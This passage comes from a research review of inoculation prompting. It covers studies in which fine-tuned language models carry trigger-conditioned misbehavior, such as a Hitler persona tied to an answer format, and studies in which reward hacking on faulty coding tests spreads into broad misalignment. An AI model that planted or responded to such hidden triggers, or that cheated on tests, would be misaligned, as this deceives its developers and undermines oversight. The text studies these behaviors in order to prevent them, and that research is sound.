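Riché and nielsrolf draw a similar distinction without using these terms. In their account, inoculation selectively reduces the unwanted behavior because the prompt already calls for it. They use "conditionalization" to mean mere dependence on the training prompt, which can happen even when the prompt doesn't call for the behavior. They found that irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about a planet, reduced the spread of learned behaviors in several experiments but increased it in one. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted behavior along with the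 unwanted one. Using many rewordings of the prompt usually brought back some of the wanted behavior, but often some of the unwanted behavior too. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from testing a model without a prompt it had learned to depend on.

Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons ignored a tone that was always on, which seems to contradict this. But those birds never pecked without the tone during training, whereas a language model has already learned to behave well in vast numbers of conversations without the inoculation prompt. Those conversations can serve as an implicit S− and make the prompt a useful signal.

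### Prompts that bring the behavior back

In earlier work, models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate reason, such as teaching, gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. This was evidence that a harmless motive prevents misbehavior from spreading. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and got the same result on ordinary questions. But when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to questions with the same wording.

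The requests for educational code varied in their wording, so this kind of dependence doesn't require an exactly repeated sentence. GPT-4o, however, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time. The original conclusion about motive is therefore better supported for GPT-4o than for GPT-4.1.

A second test used data from *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*. The dataset mixes 90 harmless-looking questions, on topics such as favorite composers, with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The answers to the 90 questions fit Adolf Hitler's biography, and only those questions ask for an unusual answer format. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 takes on Hitler's identity when a question uses the format and behaves normally otherwise. When asked its name in that format, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time.

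Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters in roleplay, and excluded one in which inoculation failed. The other nine claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time when the prompt was present, but almost never when it was absent, even if the question used the format. Blocking can't explain this, because the same prompt never produced the persona in models trained without it. The prompt must have acquired its control during training.

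Similar prompts also brought back the persona, as did prompts with the opposite meaning, which told the model not to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between training runs. With one of the similar prompts, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time.

A prohibition can bring back the behavior it forbids because the model never saw a prohibition followed by normal behavior in training, so it had no S− from which to learn that negation matters. A negated prompt also shares most of its words and its subject with the original. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result with an invented word that marked the prompts for risky advice. Negating the prompt, or replacing the word with ordinary synonyms, often still brought out misaligned behavior, though the strength of the effect again varied widely between runs.

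The choice of inoculation prompt affects how widely the behavior spreads to other prompts. When Dubiński and colleagues used a more specific prompt, about answering personal questions as a well-known person from the twentieth century might, only close paraphrases of it brought back the persona. Removing "well-known" was enough to keep the persona from returning. Some prompts that did not bring back the persona still increased other misaligned answers, so testing only for the persona would have missed them.

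Inoculation against insecure code left a broader set of triggers for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that described the code as malicious. Instructions to be truthful or honest then triggered misaligned answers, although these instructions have little in common with the training prompt and had no such effect on the original model.

Similarity in the model's activations may explain some of these surprises. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 with inoculation prompts and then tested them with various other prompts. For each prompt, they compared how strongly it brought back the suppressed behavior with how similar it was to the training context. They measured similarity both from the model's activations just before it answered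 and from the text of the prompts.

| Suppressed behavior | Model | Rank correlation with similarity of activations | Rank correlation with similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Answering in capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Answering in capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

This is a generalization gradient with the distance measured inside the learner, as Shepard recommended for animals and people. It doesn't show that similar activations cause the behavior to return. The activations came from the models after fine-tuning, and the researchers chose the layer with the strongest correlation. A developer trying to predict triggers in advance would probably get somewhat weaker results.

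### Adding a contrast to inoculation

A developer can supply an S− if the model lacks one. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models that were learning a wanted and an unwanted behavior from the same examples. In one case, the model learned to use technical terms from answers that also gave harmful financial advice. Only 5% of the available examples were free of the unwanted behavior. The researchers repeated these clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training data. They paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted behavior, and paired the rest with the inoculation prompt.

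In all six cases, this reduced the unwanted behavior under other prompts more than ordinary inoculation did, and on average it preserved more of the wanted behavior. Repeating the good examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the different prompts mattered as well as the repetition.

Varied prompts also worked better on average than a single neutral one, as the additive rule predicts for contrasting contexts. In one case, where the unwanted behavior was a poetic style, a single neutral prompt led to more spread than ordinary inoculation, while varied prompts reduced it.

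These contrasts left the behavior strong under the inoculation prompt. To weaken it there, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half the bad answers under that prompt with good ones, and the unwanted behavior fell roughly in proportion. An additive learner would do much the same. When an outcome follows a cue on only some trials, the learner's expectation of the outcome settles near the proportion of those trials in which it occurs.

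Training could also make the behavior depend on two cues at once. After training with a password, the model showed the unwanted behavior strongly when the inoculation prompt and the correct password appeared together, and much less with either one alone. Some of the good examples in this training paired the inoculation prompt with a wrong password, which favored learning the combination. As with the rats that had to combine a sound with the lighting, responding to each cue separately was not enough.

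### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

The case for inoculation is stronger in the kind of training that companies use for commercial models. *Conditional misalignment* reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' production training. The models were tested without the inoculation prompt, so the result shows that the prompt limited the spread of misalignment, but not how the models would behave if the prompt were used again.

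Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar benefit in an independent experiment. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass them only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt became broadly misaligned, while those that learned with one had misalignment scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit when they compared prompts in Olmo 7B. On the two agentic tests that usually showed the most misbehavior, rates were highest with inoculation prompts. However, their models were not consistently misaligned to begin with, which makes a reduction harder to detect.

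In reinforcement learning, unlike in the fine-tuning experiments, a model learns from its own answers. If it produces them with the inoculation prompt present, the prompt already accounts for most of what the model is learning, as in blocking. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by asking GPT-4.1 for wrong answers to trivia questions and then fine-tuning it on those answers with the same prompt. They discarded every answer containing a word that begins with "a," because otherwise the model would have had almost nothing to learn. For comparison, they trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers from another model.

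When tested with the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time after training on its own answers and about 22% of the time after training on the other model's. After training on its own answers, it did not misbehave when given a similar prompt or one with the opposite meaning. The advantage of training on a model's own answers was also large in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B, another open model. In a further test with those two models, misbehavior increased as the training answers became less probable for the model, as one would expect if larger errors cause more learning.

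Reasoning before answering also helped, and the models in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments did this. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers from Qwen3-32B and tested it with the inoculation prompt. The rate of misaligned answers was 18.4% when Qwen had answered without reasoning, and 3.1% when it had reasoned first and the training data included its reasoning. The rate was 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers that followed it, so the text of the reasoning accounts for only a small part of the improvement. That text may have explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, making the lie look less malicious.

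Teaching a model in advance that a behavior is acceptable doesn't seem to work as well as saying so during training. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training tasks. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged, but its endorsement poorly predicted how learning to cheat would affect the rest of its behavior. After it learned to cheat, its average misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents.
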